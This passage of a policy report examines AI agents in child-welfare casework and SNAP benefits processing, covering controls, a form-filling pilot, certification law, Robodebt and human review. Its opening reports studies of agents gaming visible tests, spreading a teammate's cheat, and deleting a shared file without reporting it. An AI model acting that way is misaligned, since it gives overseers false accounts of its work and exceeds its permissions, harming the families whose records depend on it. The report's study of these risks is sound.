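| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little. The scenarios are not casework, so the results don't imply that 4.1% of Hanley's visits would be fictitious. But any caseworker would recognize one of Faisal's examples, in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

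Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most in Gray Swan's tests and came first in all three rounds of Banerjee and colleagues' tests. A county that chose a model by task success alone could therefore pick the one most likely to cheat.

How staff set the task also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. A "visit done" box that the agent can tick is this kind of visible test.

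Cheating also spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If several agents share the county's visit log, staff should correct any false entry and hide the original from the agents, keeping a copy that only people can see.

### Five controls

1. **Keep legal deadlines outside the model.** An ordinary program should calculate them from fixed rules that a lawyer has checked, and the agent should be able to read the dates but not change them. In Toronto, that would cover the plan due in the first month, the monthly contact and the six-month review. Agents are still unreliable at finding rules in documents. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, lists a best score of 51.3% on a banking test where agents have to work from unstructured documents. Someone has to update the program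 when the law changes, and a mistake in it would affect every family at once.

2. **Check that contact is safe.** The file needs a separate entry with Teresa's number, her language, the hours when she can talk, whether texts and voicemail are safe, and the date she last confirmed all this in private. The messaging software should refuse to send anything if the entry is empty or more than, say, three months old. A text could read, in Portuguese, "Hi Teresa, it's Ruth. Still OK for Tuesday at 10?" A reply should never cancel a visit until Hanley has spoken to Teresa. Hanley should still approve each text, because she may know that the partner moved in last week. Vague messages are easier to ignore, so the county may have a few more missed visits.

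3. **Require approval to move a visit back.** The agent can choose any slot before the due date by itself. To go past that date it should need Hanley's approval, and a second postponement in a row should need her supervisor's. The request should show how many days have passed since anyone saw the children and how often the visit has already moved, because each delay looks small by itself. Yu and colleagues' test has a useful design for this. The agent could only draft a change, and separate software carried it out once the customer had confirmed the details. In the county, Hanley or her supervisor would do the confirming.

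4. **Demand proof of completion.** A visit should count as done only when Hanley signs a dated note of which children she saw and whether she saw them alone. The agent should have no permission to write that entry. The system also needs separate entries for "tried, nobody answered" and "did not go", so that neither passes for a visit. Her phone's location could show that she reached the house, but not that she saw Caio, and it would create a record of where every family lives, including those in hiding. It is better for a supervisor to phone a few families each month, on their safe numbers, and ask when somebody last came. That would also catch a caseworker who writes up a visit she didn't make.

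5. **Send an alert when nothing happens.** If there is no signed note by the evening of the visit, Hanley should get a message, and her supervisor should get one the next morning. The alerts should continue until someone records a reason and a new date. They should come from a separate program, because an agent that has crashed can't report its own silence, and staff need a way to stop the agent and take over its diary by hand. In Surrey, a simple timer set to ten working days would have gone off by the middle of May, nearly three months before staff went to the wrong house. It would have helped only if it had reached a named person with the time to make the visit.

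## Completing benefit applications and processing claims

In the plan, Hanley also promises to help Teresa fill in the SNAP application. An eligibility worker in the benefits office then decides whether the family qualifies and for how much.

Hanley should look for everything Teresa's family can claim. Odete is 74, for example, and SNAP lets households deduct some medical costs of members aged 60 or over, so a good helper would ask about her pharmacy receipts. The eligibility worker, by contrast, has to apply the rules even when they reduce the benefit.

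If the same agent helped Teresa apply and processed her claim, it could cut her benefits based on what she said while getting help. Suppose she mentions that her brother Paulo has been sleeping on the sofa. SNAP generally treats people who buy and cook food together as one household, so his wages may count, and Teresa must answer questions about this truthfully. But Hanley can explain the question before Teresa answers it, whereas an agent working for the benefits office might just record the remark. A county should use separate systems for the two jobs and keep the helper's conversations out of the benefits office's files.

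Propel, which makes an app for people on benefits, concludes in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* that an agent should only assist applicants, as an outreach worker does, because US law can't hold software liable for what it submits. It reports that Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, took on a larger role in 2015, when it began sending states SNAP applications for its users. Intuit named itself as their authorised representative, someone with legal power to act for an applicant. States received applications containing nothing but symbols, and Intuit shut the service down by 30 January. Propel has also tested leading AI agents on SNAP applications. The agents found the right website and noticed discrepancies, but they entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. Propel gives no error counts.

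### The form-filling pilot in Riverside County

Nava Labs, part of the public benefit corporation Nava, built its agent for the Riverside County Children and Families Commission (First 5 Riverside County). The commission helps families with young children and doesn't decide SNAP claims. Its frontline staff spent about half their time on benefit applications, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025). Google's charitable arm paid for the early work.

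The caseworker uses the agent while talking to the client, and an application goes roughly like this:

1. The agent looks up the client in the commission's case system and scans the form.
2. It lists the information it can't find, and the caseworker asks the client for it.
3. It opens a browser on a remote computer, goes to the benefits website and types in the answers while the caseworker watches.
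4. It pauses if it reaches a gap that it shouldn't guess at, such as a Social Security number.
5. It shows a summary of every answer and where each one came from.
6. The caseworker and client correct the answers, and the caseworker submits the form.

The agent is not allowed to decide whether anyone is eligible, but it may warn the caseworker about something odd. Nava Labs gives the example of a man over 70 applying for pregnancy-related support.

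A coloured dot shows whether the agent is working, has stopped or is waiting while the caseworker edits. The first prototypes displayed the agent's full commentary as it worked, which confused staff, so the tool now hides the list of actions until someone opens it. Labels show whether the agent copied each answer from a record or inferred it. The agent's messages avoid "I" because Nava Labs found that first-person wording makes it less clear that the caseworker is responsible for the form.

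At the start, the agent asks the caseworker for missing information. During the session, it may ask her to confirm something important, such as whether the client's job has changed in the past year. At the end, it asks her to review the whole form. She can interrupt the agent at any time. "Stop" halts it until she gives new instructions or edits the form herself. "Take control" lets her use the agent's browser, and when she hands it back, the agent continues from her changes.

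The tool asks the caseworker to approve only some steps, which makes careful review easier, although Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant*, the public page for the tool's code, describes her as approving every step. Suppose a form has 100 fields and the agent gets 97 right. If Hanley had to approve each one, she would have cause to reject only three. After 40 correct answers in a row, she would expect the next to be correct too, and with Teresa waiting across the table, she would approve them faster. If the agent asked her only about the eight answers it had inferred, she would have time to look at each.

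The drawback is that the other 92 get less attention. An agent can accurately copy a phone number from a file that is two years out of date, and the label will correctly show that it came from the file. So Hanley should still ask Teresa about anything that changes often, such as her address, her hours and who lives with her.

The tool also records its browser sessions for debugging and auditing. A recording would show exactly when a wrong answer was entered, but it may also put Teresa's Social Security number and income on an outside company's servers. The county should set a deletion date for each recording, as it would for the audio of a visit.

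### What the pilot has shown so far

Twenty public-facing staff were due to test the tool from February to June 2026. About a dozen were using it in March, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery*, and staff later used it with real families. One of them said in a webinar that she had more time to talk to clients because she no longer had to fill in every section of every form.

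Nava Labs and two of the commission's staff presented the results online on 27 August. In early December, Nava's *Artificial intelligence* page listed the event but no written report of the results, and there seem to be no published figures on time saved, accuracy or use of the stop button. The public evidence therefore shows that caseworkers could use the agent and liked it, but not that their applications were faster or more accurate.

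Nava also evaluated the tool it had built. In March, First 5 Riverside County's *Approve Contract with Nava PBC for Form-Filling Agent Pilot* (2026) asked commissioners to pay Nava up to $175,000 to continue the pilot through October and complete a "structured evaluation". The request cited strong staff preference for the tool and early signs that it helped their work. Nava has been open about some failures, including the agent's wrong answer about homelessness, but someone else should also count the tool's errors because Nava hopes other counties will adopt it.

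One of its measures is also hard to interpret. Nava Labs counts how often caseworkers press "Stop" or "Take control" as a sign of trust and accuracy. If Hanley never presses either, the agent may be making no mistakes, or she may have stopped watching. A county could learn more by having someone outside the project compare a random sample of submitted forms with the clients' pay slips, rent receipts and other papers. The county should also time each application from the first question to submission, including review, and later check what the benefits office decided.

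A county should also read the contract. Under First 5 Riverside County's *Data Sharing Agreement*, which covered the free part of the pilot, Nava supplied the software "as is" and limited its liability for damages to the lesser of $7,000 and what the commission had paid. The commission had paid nothing, so the limit was zero. The later paid contract may have different terms.

### One wrong income figure

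Suppose Teresa has found part-time cleaning work, and her latest pay slip shows $480 for two weeks. The agent misses the dates and treats the amount as one week's pay. Benefits offices commonly multiply weekly pay by 4.3 to get a monthly figure, and two-weekly pay by 2.15. The form therefore lists her monthly income as $2,064 instead of $1,032.

SNAP excludes a fifth of wages and then reduces the benefit by about 30 cents for each dollar of income left after other deductions. The extra $1,032 could therefore reduce the family's benefit by about $250 a month, depending on their rent and other costs.

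| Where someone could catch it | What would reveal the mistake | Why it might slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | The agent asks how often Teresa's employer pays her | It already has a figure, so it lists no gap |
| Confirmation during the session | Income is a field where the agent should pause | It pauses when information is missing, not when it has made a confident guess |
| Source label | "Inferred from pay slip" sends Hanley to the slip, which covers 14 days | She sees $480 on the slip and looks no further |
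| Final review | Teresa knows she doesn't earn $2,000 a month | The summary is in English, and she thinks of her pay by the fortnight |
| Benefits office | The eligibility worker compares the slip with the form | The office is short of staff, or its own software makes the same mistake |
| Decision letter | The benefit is lower than it should be | Teresa doesn't know what it should be |

The first two checks work only if the agent notices when it is uncertain. The county can fix this by requiring the question about pay frequency on every application, even when the file looks complete.

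Teresa is the best person to catch the mistake, but if Hanley asks her "Is $2,064 right?", she may say yes because the figure is already on an official form. Hanley should instead ask "How much was your last pay, and how many weeks was it for?" so that Teresa gives the answer herself. Hanley should ask in Portuguese, through an interpreter if she needs one, before showing Teresa the agent's figure.

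Teresa then signs the application. SNAP applicants declare under penalty of perjury that their answers are true, so she becomes responsible for a number the agent chose. In this example the mistake hurts only her family. If the agent had instead treated a weekly pay slip as covering two weeks, her income would have looked half as large as it was, and the state might have overpaid her by about $250 a month. After six months the state could demand $1,500 back, because households generally have to repay even innocent overpayments. If the state decided she had lied on purpose, she could lose her own SNAP benefits for a year.

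Propel recommends that an agent never tick a legal declaration unless the user sees the full text, and that users be able to review anything that may affect their eligibility. It also wants applications to be marked to show that an agent helped, which California's BenefitsCal website already allows. The mark could protect Teresa, because an investigator would know to ask where the figure came from. It could also make the office more suspicious of her, so states should compare how often they refuse marked and unmarked applications. Hanley should give Teresa a copy of the form with its source labels, which would be her best evidence that the mistake wasn't a lie.

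### Who may certify a SNAP claim

Certifying a claim means deciding that a household qualifies and how much it will get. Federal law reserves this for merit personnel, public employees whom the state hires and promotes under civil-service rules. Others, such as charity workers and contractors, may help with applications and collect proof. The rule therefore doesn't stop Hanley from using a form-filling agent, but it limits how the benefits office can use one.

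The US Department of Agriculture's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) explains how the rule applies to software. The department accepts a good deal of automation by bots that follow fixed rules, provided that states notify it of major changes. In Georgia, a bot prepares some renewals when the household has sent documents electronically for everything it reported. The bot fills in the information and flags mismatches, but a merit worker reviews and certifies the case. In Illinois, a bot processes a household's periodic report by itself if the report is complete and shows no changes. Otherwise, the bot passes it to a merit worker.

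Georgia's bot stops for approval, while the one in Illinois acts alone on the easiest reports. That seems reasonable, because the family usually keeps its food benefit. A bot in Texas is riskier. It compares death records with the state's files, and if they match perfectly for someone who lives alone, it sends a notice that the benefit will end. Official records sometimes list living people as dead, and such a person would have to notice the letter and prove the state wrong.

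A state must get the department's approval before it uses AI, rather than just notify it. The state must explain how the design reduces bias, how the change would affect access to SNAP and the work of merit staff, and how it would audit individual actions if a client appealed. The agent AWS imagines, which would approve renewals at 92% confidence, would have to meet these requirements and would still conflict with the rule on who may certify.

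That rule may be loosening. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (14 May 2026) invites states to propose trials in which people outside the merit system certify claims. The department is reviewing the requirement after the federal personnel office told states they could choose their own staffing methods where no other law prevented this. The memo is about human workers and doesn't mention AI, so a state can't treat it as permission for an agent to decide claims. But if a contractor's staff certify claims and the contractor is paid per finished case, the staff will have a strong reason to accept whatever their software proposes. A state that applies for a trial should specify how much time these workers must spend on each case and which software they may use.

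The department also wants to know whether such changes harm older and disabled people. It published a notice in January 2026 and took comments until March. States would report separately on households with an elderly or disabled member, according to *USDA Refines SNAP Change Reporting for States* (2026), a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA. They would report every quarter, from the quarter before a pilot or launch until a year after full introduction, and give extra data on bots and non-merit staff. PRIA gives the age as 65, though SNAP normally counts people as elderly from 60. The Duartes would be in this group under either cutoff because of Odete.

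Starting a quarter early gives the state a baseline. If refusals of households like the Duartes rose from 10% to 14% after a bot was introduced, the state would have a reason to look at the bot. But the figures would arrive months after a family first went without food, and a total can't show which refusals were wrong, so a state should also re-read a sample of the refusals.

### Which mistakes cost a state money

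A 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, has given states a much stronger financial reason to avoid payment errors in SNAP. The federal government used to pay for all SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 most states will pay a share if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The share is 5% of benefits for error rates from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. The national error rate was almost 11% in 2024. States' share of administrative costs has also risen from half to three-quarters, so they have to improve accuracy while paying more for their own staff.

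The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so in that respect the law rewards accuracy. Accuracy also helps clients, because an overpayment can become a debt. But the rate covers only households that receive benefits. If the office wrongly refuses Teresa, the error counts towards a separate measure that doesn't affect the state's share.

Suppose a state pays out $1 billion in benefits, $61 million of it in error. Its error rate is 6.1%, so it owes $50 million. Families whose wages change every week receive $10 million of the benefits and account for $3 million of the errors. If the state demanded so much proof from these families that they all dropped out, errors would fall to $58 million out of $990 million. The error rate would be 5.9% and the state would owe nothing, although most of those families were entitled to help.

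AI agents could cause eligible people to lose benefits without any official intending it. A manager might tell an agent to reduce payment errors, and the agent might then ask for another pay slip whenever two figures differ by a few dollars. Each request would be reasonable, but some eligible people would give up. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that eligible people can already lose benefits when their income figures differ slightly between two applications. After the pandemic, 17 million people lost Medicaid for procedural reasons such as missing paperwork, according to Propel.

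Propel also reports that Arizona's SNAP caseload has fallen by nearly half since H.R. 1. The law also tightened eligibility rules, so the drop alone doesn't show that people were wrongly refused. But Amanda Renteria, chief executive of the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should watch for sharp drops of this kind. In Arkansas, a state algorithm cut home-care hours for thousands of people before a lawyer challenged it. States should give wrongful refusals the same weight as payment errors when they judge an agent, even though federal law doesn't.

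Some tools reduce errors without making it harder to claim. According to Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch*, Nava had six weeks to help Pennsylvania build a system that catches bad document uploads before they reach a caseworker. If Teresa uploads a blurred photo of her pay slip, she benefits from finding out that evening instead of in a refusal letter three weeks later. The system would help her less if it rejected a readable slip and gave her no way to reach a person.

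Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are working on a tool for the eligibility workers themselves. Their SNAP Policy Navigator uses Anthropic's model Claude to answer questions about federal, state and county rules, according to StateScoop's *Code For America partners with Anthropic on AI tools for SNAP caseworkers*. They announced the pilot in 2026 and don't seem to have published results by early December. The tool looks up policy through an open standard for connecting models to outside data. This can give Claude the right rule, but Claude may still apply it incorrectly to Teresa's pay.

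When Claude answers policy questions, the worker still makes the decision, though in an experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, a chatbot's wrong suggestions made their answers less accurate. The partners also plan for Claude to review eligibility documents. A state should test this use separately before allowing it, because the worker may then never look at documents such as pay slips herself.

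### Michigan and Robodebt

Two earlier systems show what can happen when a government automates accusations as well as payments. Neither used a language model.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated differences as possible fraud. Some differences were false because MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits appeared to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks on benefits.

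The system sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't, it could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. By August 2015 it had accused about 40,000 people. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. Of the findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. The state returned about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

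Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with the scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015 its welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly total from the tax office. If the two didn't agree and the person couldn't explain why, the department divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and correctly claimed benefits for the other six, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The department then billed the student for benefits they had been entitled to, and the student had to find pay slips from years earlier to prove the bill was wrong.

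The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

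### What a present-day agent would repeat

A current agent would probably avoid the arithmetic mistake if it had the right documents. It could read the student's pay slips, see that the job ended in December and record no income for the later fortnights. It could also explain in plain language why two figures differed, or ask the employer when the job ended. An agent working for the student could find the old slips and draft a reply within the deadline, which few people managed alone.

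But the averaging was a choice by people who wanted to recover money and had only yearly totals for many claimants. An agent with the same totals and the same instruction would still have to guess, and might average too. Even an excellent model would not by itself fix the other faults, because a department using it could still make people disprove an accusation, treat a failure to reply as an answer, and begin collecting before anyone had checked, as both schemes did.

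An agent could also make wrong debts harder to challenge as a group. Robodebt applied one crude formula to everyone, so once lawyers understood it, they could challenge hundreds of thousands of debts together. An agent might misread a date for one person and a job title for another, then write each a fluent, specific letter. Each case would look like a separate dispute, and Teresa would have no way of knowing that thousands of others had received wrong debt letters too.

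A benefits office can guard against this by limiting how it acts on a mismatch. The agent may flag one and draft a question to the client, but if she doesn't reply, the office should try another way of reaching her. A merit worker should find evidence for the weeks in question before the office sends a bill or stops a payment, and the bill should show that evidence week by week so that Teresa can see which week is wrong. This would take longer and recover less money in the first year, but it would have prevented most of the Michigan accusations, because there was no evidence for many of the weeks involved.

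## Making human review catch errors

Almost every safeguard for the Duartes so far ends with a person checking the work. Hanley checks the draft note, a supervisor reads the referral behind the summary, and a merit worker looks for evidence before the benefits office sends a bill. But people often let mistakes through. In Michigan, for example, 44% of the fraud findings that staff had some part in were wrong.

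### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent summarises the Duartes' file before a court hearing, and Hanley's supervisor has to approve the summary. She needs the file, because without it she can judge only whether the summary sounds right. She needs to know enough about the family and the rules to recognise a mistake, and have time to look for one. She also needs the authority to change or reject the summary without asking the team that bought the software.

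Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software without extra work or fear of punishment. Agencies often break this rule in small ways. If "approve" takes one click, while "reject" opens a form with a required explanation and the case counts as late until she finishes it, she will learn to approve. The county could also ask for a one-line reason on a random tenth of approvals, so that agreeing isn't always quicker. It should also promise in writing that nobody will be disciplined for overruling the software in good faith, even if the software was right.

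A reviewer needs authority, experience and time to catch errors, and can't make up for lacking one with the others. For example, a supervisor with full authority and twenty years' experience still can't check a 300-page file in four minutes.

### The Los Angeles experiment

The best evidence on how caseworkers respond to software's mistakes comes from a randomised experiment in 2025. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits a 45-question test on California's SNAP rules. The questions covered mistakes that auditors often find in SNAP cases, such as an office failing to deduct a medical cost. At least two SNAP auditors confirmed the correct answer to each question.

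Thirty-one of the caseworkers, chosen at random, saw a short profile of the client, the question and four or five possible answers. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion, which appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing. The researchers had chosen every suggestion in advance to control how many were wrong. They used ten levels of accuracy, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

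| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers would have scored 20% to 25% by guessing. The suggestions helped a good deal on average, and better suggestions helped more. But they saved almost no time. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

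### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Gosciak and colleagues measured it on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly without a suggestion and 18.5% correctly with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%.

Caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. On average they thought about 76% of the suggestions were correct, but their estimates were almost unrelated to the true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They agreed with the chatbot about as often when it was poor as when it was good. Those who had agreed with it on earlier questions tended to keep agreeing, so they seem to have relied on it more out of habit than by judging each answer.

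The same habit also led caseworkers to reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance. On the hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct could have scored 100% by copying them. They scored only 65%, though this was still far above the 22% that caseworkers scored alone. Gains in caseworkers' scores began to lag behind gains in the chatbot's accuracy when it reached about 80%, and fell well behind above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much bigger problem than over-reliance.

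By simple count, caseworkers would make more errors despite correct suggestions than because of wrong ones. Suppose a caseworker answers 100 questions like the study's, with suggestions that are 85% accurate, which is how a real chatbot built by Nava scored on the study's questions. She would get about 23 questions wrong despite seeing a correct suggestion. She would get about 12 more wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion, but she would have missed about nine of those anyway, so the wrong suggestions would add only about three errors.

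However, the two kinds of error affect clients differently. If a caseworker ignores a correct suggestion about Odete's pharmacy receipts, Teresa is usually no worse off than she would be without the chatbot. If the caseworker had the right answer but changed it because of a wrong suggestion, the chatbot has cost the family money. A county should therefore be wary of training that simply tells staff to trust the tool more, because they would follow more bad suggestions as well as more good ones.

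### How accurate suggestions must be before they help

The experiment's results can show how often a suggestion must be right before staff do better with it than without it. Let N be the caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, C their accuracy with a correct one and W their accuracy with a wrong one. If a share p of suggestions is correct, their accuracy with the tool is pC + (1 − p)W. Setting this equal to N gives the break-even point:

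p = (N − W) / (C − W)

For all 35 questions, that is (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. The result varies widely by level of difficulty.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

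The effect of a suggestion depends on how much the caseworker already knows. On an easy question, a correct suggestion raises her accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, because she would probably have been right anyway, while a wrong one lowers it by about 45. The tool therefore has to be right more than four times for every time it is wrong to improve her accuracy. On a hard question, a wrong suggestion lowers her accuracy only a little and a correct one raises it a lot, so even a poor tool helps. Most of the 35 questions were hard, which is why the overall figure is so low.

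The 36% applies only to this mix of questions. The full 45-question tests also included many questions on which no caseworker saw a wrong suggestion, and unaided caseworkers scored higher on these. Gosciak and colleagues fitted a line to scores on the full tests, which gives a break-even point of about 48%, slightly below the lowest accuracy they tested.

The 81% is also uncertain because it is based on four questions. The researchers classed questions as easy if the group without suggestions did well on them, so some may have qualified by luck. If caseworkers' true accuracy on these questions was 70% rather than 75%, the break-even point would fall to 72%. But the calculation also treats a new mistake as no worse than a missed improvement. If the county counted each new mistake double, the break-even point on easy questions would rise to about 90%.

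These figures matter for how software offers help. In the experiment, a suggestion appeared beside every question. In a separate 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers, staff consulted it only when they wanted to. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and that use declined over time. If people mostly ask when they are stuck, a chatbot that answers only when asked gets mainly hard questions, where it can help without being very accurate. A form-filling agent has to be much more accurate because it proposes an answer for every field, including Teresa's date of birth and other things Hanley already knows.

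Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot for questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility. That would be sensible for questions caseworkers can answer well themselves. But without help they got hard questions wrong 78% of the time, and a client wrongly told she can't claim may never apply. For hard questions, it would be better to let caseworkers see the chatbot's suggestion but require them to find the rule in the policy manual, or ask an expert, before answering the client.

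### What the experiment left out

The experiment's biggest limit is that caseworkers were asked not to check the suggestions using Google, chatbots or other outside help, although nearly 45% of them normally used Google more than once a day at work. It therefore shows how well people judge whether an answer sounds right, which is less than a full review against the source. Caseworkers with manuals and time would probably catch more errors. But a reviewer with only 30 seconds, too little time to open the file, is in much the same position as the caseworkers in the experiment.

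Other features of the design probably exaggerate the effects of the suggestions. SNAP auditors and researchers picked the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one for each question. Participants also didn't have to work out what to ask the chatbot. When the researchers gave Nava's chatbot 89 of the questions without answer options, its accuracy dropped from 85% to 76%. Caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

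About 37% of the caseworkers failed a difficult attention check midway through the test. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, because people at work are often distracted too, and the results without them were similar. One of the researchers works for Nava Labs, which developed the chatbot that inspired the study. Chen and colleagues write in a summary for Nava that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This must be a relative improvement, since accuracy in the experiment rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%.

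The suggestions came from models that are now old, but the researchers set the accuracy themselves, so the findings about people don't depend on any one model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which may make review harder, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

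Checking a note is also different from answering questions about rules. Hanley already knows most of the facts in a draft about her own visit, so checking them is like answering the easy questions, where a plausible error can make her doubt what she knows. Checking a summary of a family the reviewer has never met is more like answering the hard questions.

### Time to check

The Disclosure and Barring Service requires its triage staff to review the source material behind each AI summary, and each person handles about 75 referrals a month. If a referral has 60 pages and each page takes two minutes to read carefully, reading 75 referrals would take 150 hours, roughly a full working month, before staff had made or recorded any decisions. Many referrals may be much shorter, but the service should publish their typical length and the time staff spend on each so that outsiders can tell whether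 the requirement is realistic.

If a team can't read every file in full, it should concentrate on the cases it is about to close. Illingworth explains that when the service is inclined to bar someone, it sends them a letter with the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond. That person knows the facts and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. But if a caseworker closes a case because the summary left out page 41, no one gets such a letter, and the child on page 41 has no way to object. The same is true when Hanley's county closes a referral about Caio.

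Managers can measure review time without watching staff, because the case system usually records when someone opens a document. A monthly report could show how often staff approved a summary without opening the file behind it. It is better to use these figures to set caseloads than to grade staff, because individual targets would soon lead people to open files without reading them.

Worcestershire County Council's proposal to remove 22 full-time social-care posts shows how easily staff can lose time for review. Eichler reports that the council plans to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs in all. The council estimates that its transcription tool frees 20% to 30% of each social worker's time. Replacing the hours of 22 full-time staff would take all the time saved by 110 social workers at the low estimate, or by 73 at the high one.

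That leaves no time for checking drafts. If careful checking takes a third of the saved time, the council would need 110 to 165 social workers to cover the same hours, and families would still get no more of their attention. Before it cuts the posts, the council should list whose saved hours will cover the work, after subtracting the time for checks. It may then find that it can cut fewer posts, or that some work will stop.

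In the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement of its AI guidance, Isabelle Trowler, England's chief social worker for children, said that organisations must take responsibility for supporting the use of AI. The clearest example of that support is time, because Hanley can't reduce her own caseload even if she decides to check every draft.

### When the law counts human involvement as meaningful

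Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, including for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under guidance that the EU's data-protection regulators endorsed in 2018, an agency can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

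In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a person's credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, if a benefits office nearly always stops payments when a fraud score is high, the score may count as the decision even though an official signs the letter.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules, under which a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations have to consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Department for Education's guidance on AI in social care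 is non-statutory, so it can't determine what the law requires.

The British rules are looser than the EU's in that an organisation may now take many significant decisions by software alone, provided that it tells people, lets them respond and contest the decision, and gives them access to a human who can intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A council would then generally need either the person's explicit consent, which is rarely freely given when a public authority asks for it, or a law that requires or authorises the decision together with a substantial public interest. Because social-care files are full of health information, for most serious decisions about a family like the Duartes an English council would need either such a law or a person who is really involved.

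Suppose an officer in an English council approves 60 benefit renewals an hour on software's recommendation. She has one minute for each, so her involvement would be hard to call meaningful even if she could refuse them all. The case for meaningful involvement would be much stronger for a supervisor who reads the referral about Caio, forms a view and sometimes departs from the software's proposal. The council should keep evidence of this, such as the time spent on each case and the share of proposals that staff changed. If they changed none of several thousand, the software may be excellent, but a court might reasonably suspect that staff weren't checking its proposals.

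The legal test has a large gap because it applies only to decisions, and a summary usually isn't one. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that claimants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary, which is what the official reads. An official could have full authority, think hard about the claim and still refuse it because the summary includes something the claimant never said. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) lists inadequate safeguards against this among its concerns. It also considers the government's principle that there should be meaningful human control at the right stage.

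Passing the legal test does not mean that a reviewer will catch errors. In the Los Angeles experiment, wrong suggestions from the chatbot halved caseworkers' accuracy, even though every caseworker was free to ignore it.

The Duartes' county is in the United States, so neither law applies to it. It could still adopt the European regulators' standard as its own policy, as long as it also tests how many errors its reviewers find.

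### Which remedies work

Few of the common remedies have been through a trial with caseworkers, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | Evidence that people catch more errors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Weak so far, though they increase trust | Nobody may open them |
| Confidence scores | Mixed | People and software may make the same mistakes |
| Judging before seeing the suggestion | Good in laboratory experiments | Takes time and is unpopular |
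| Planted errors | Indirect, from visual search and airport security | A false statement could reach a real file |
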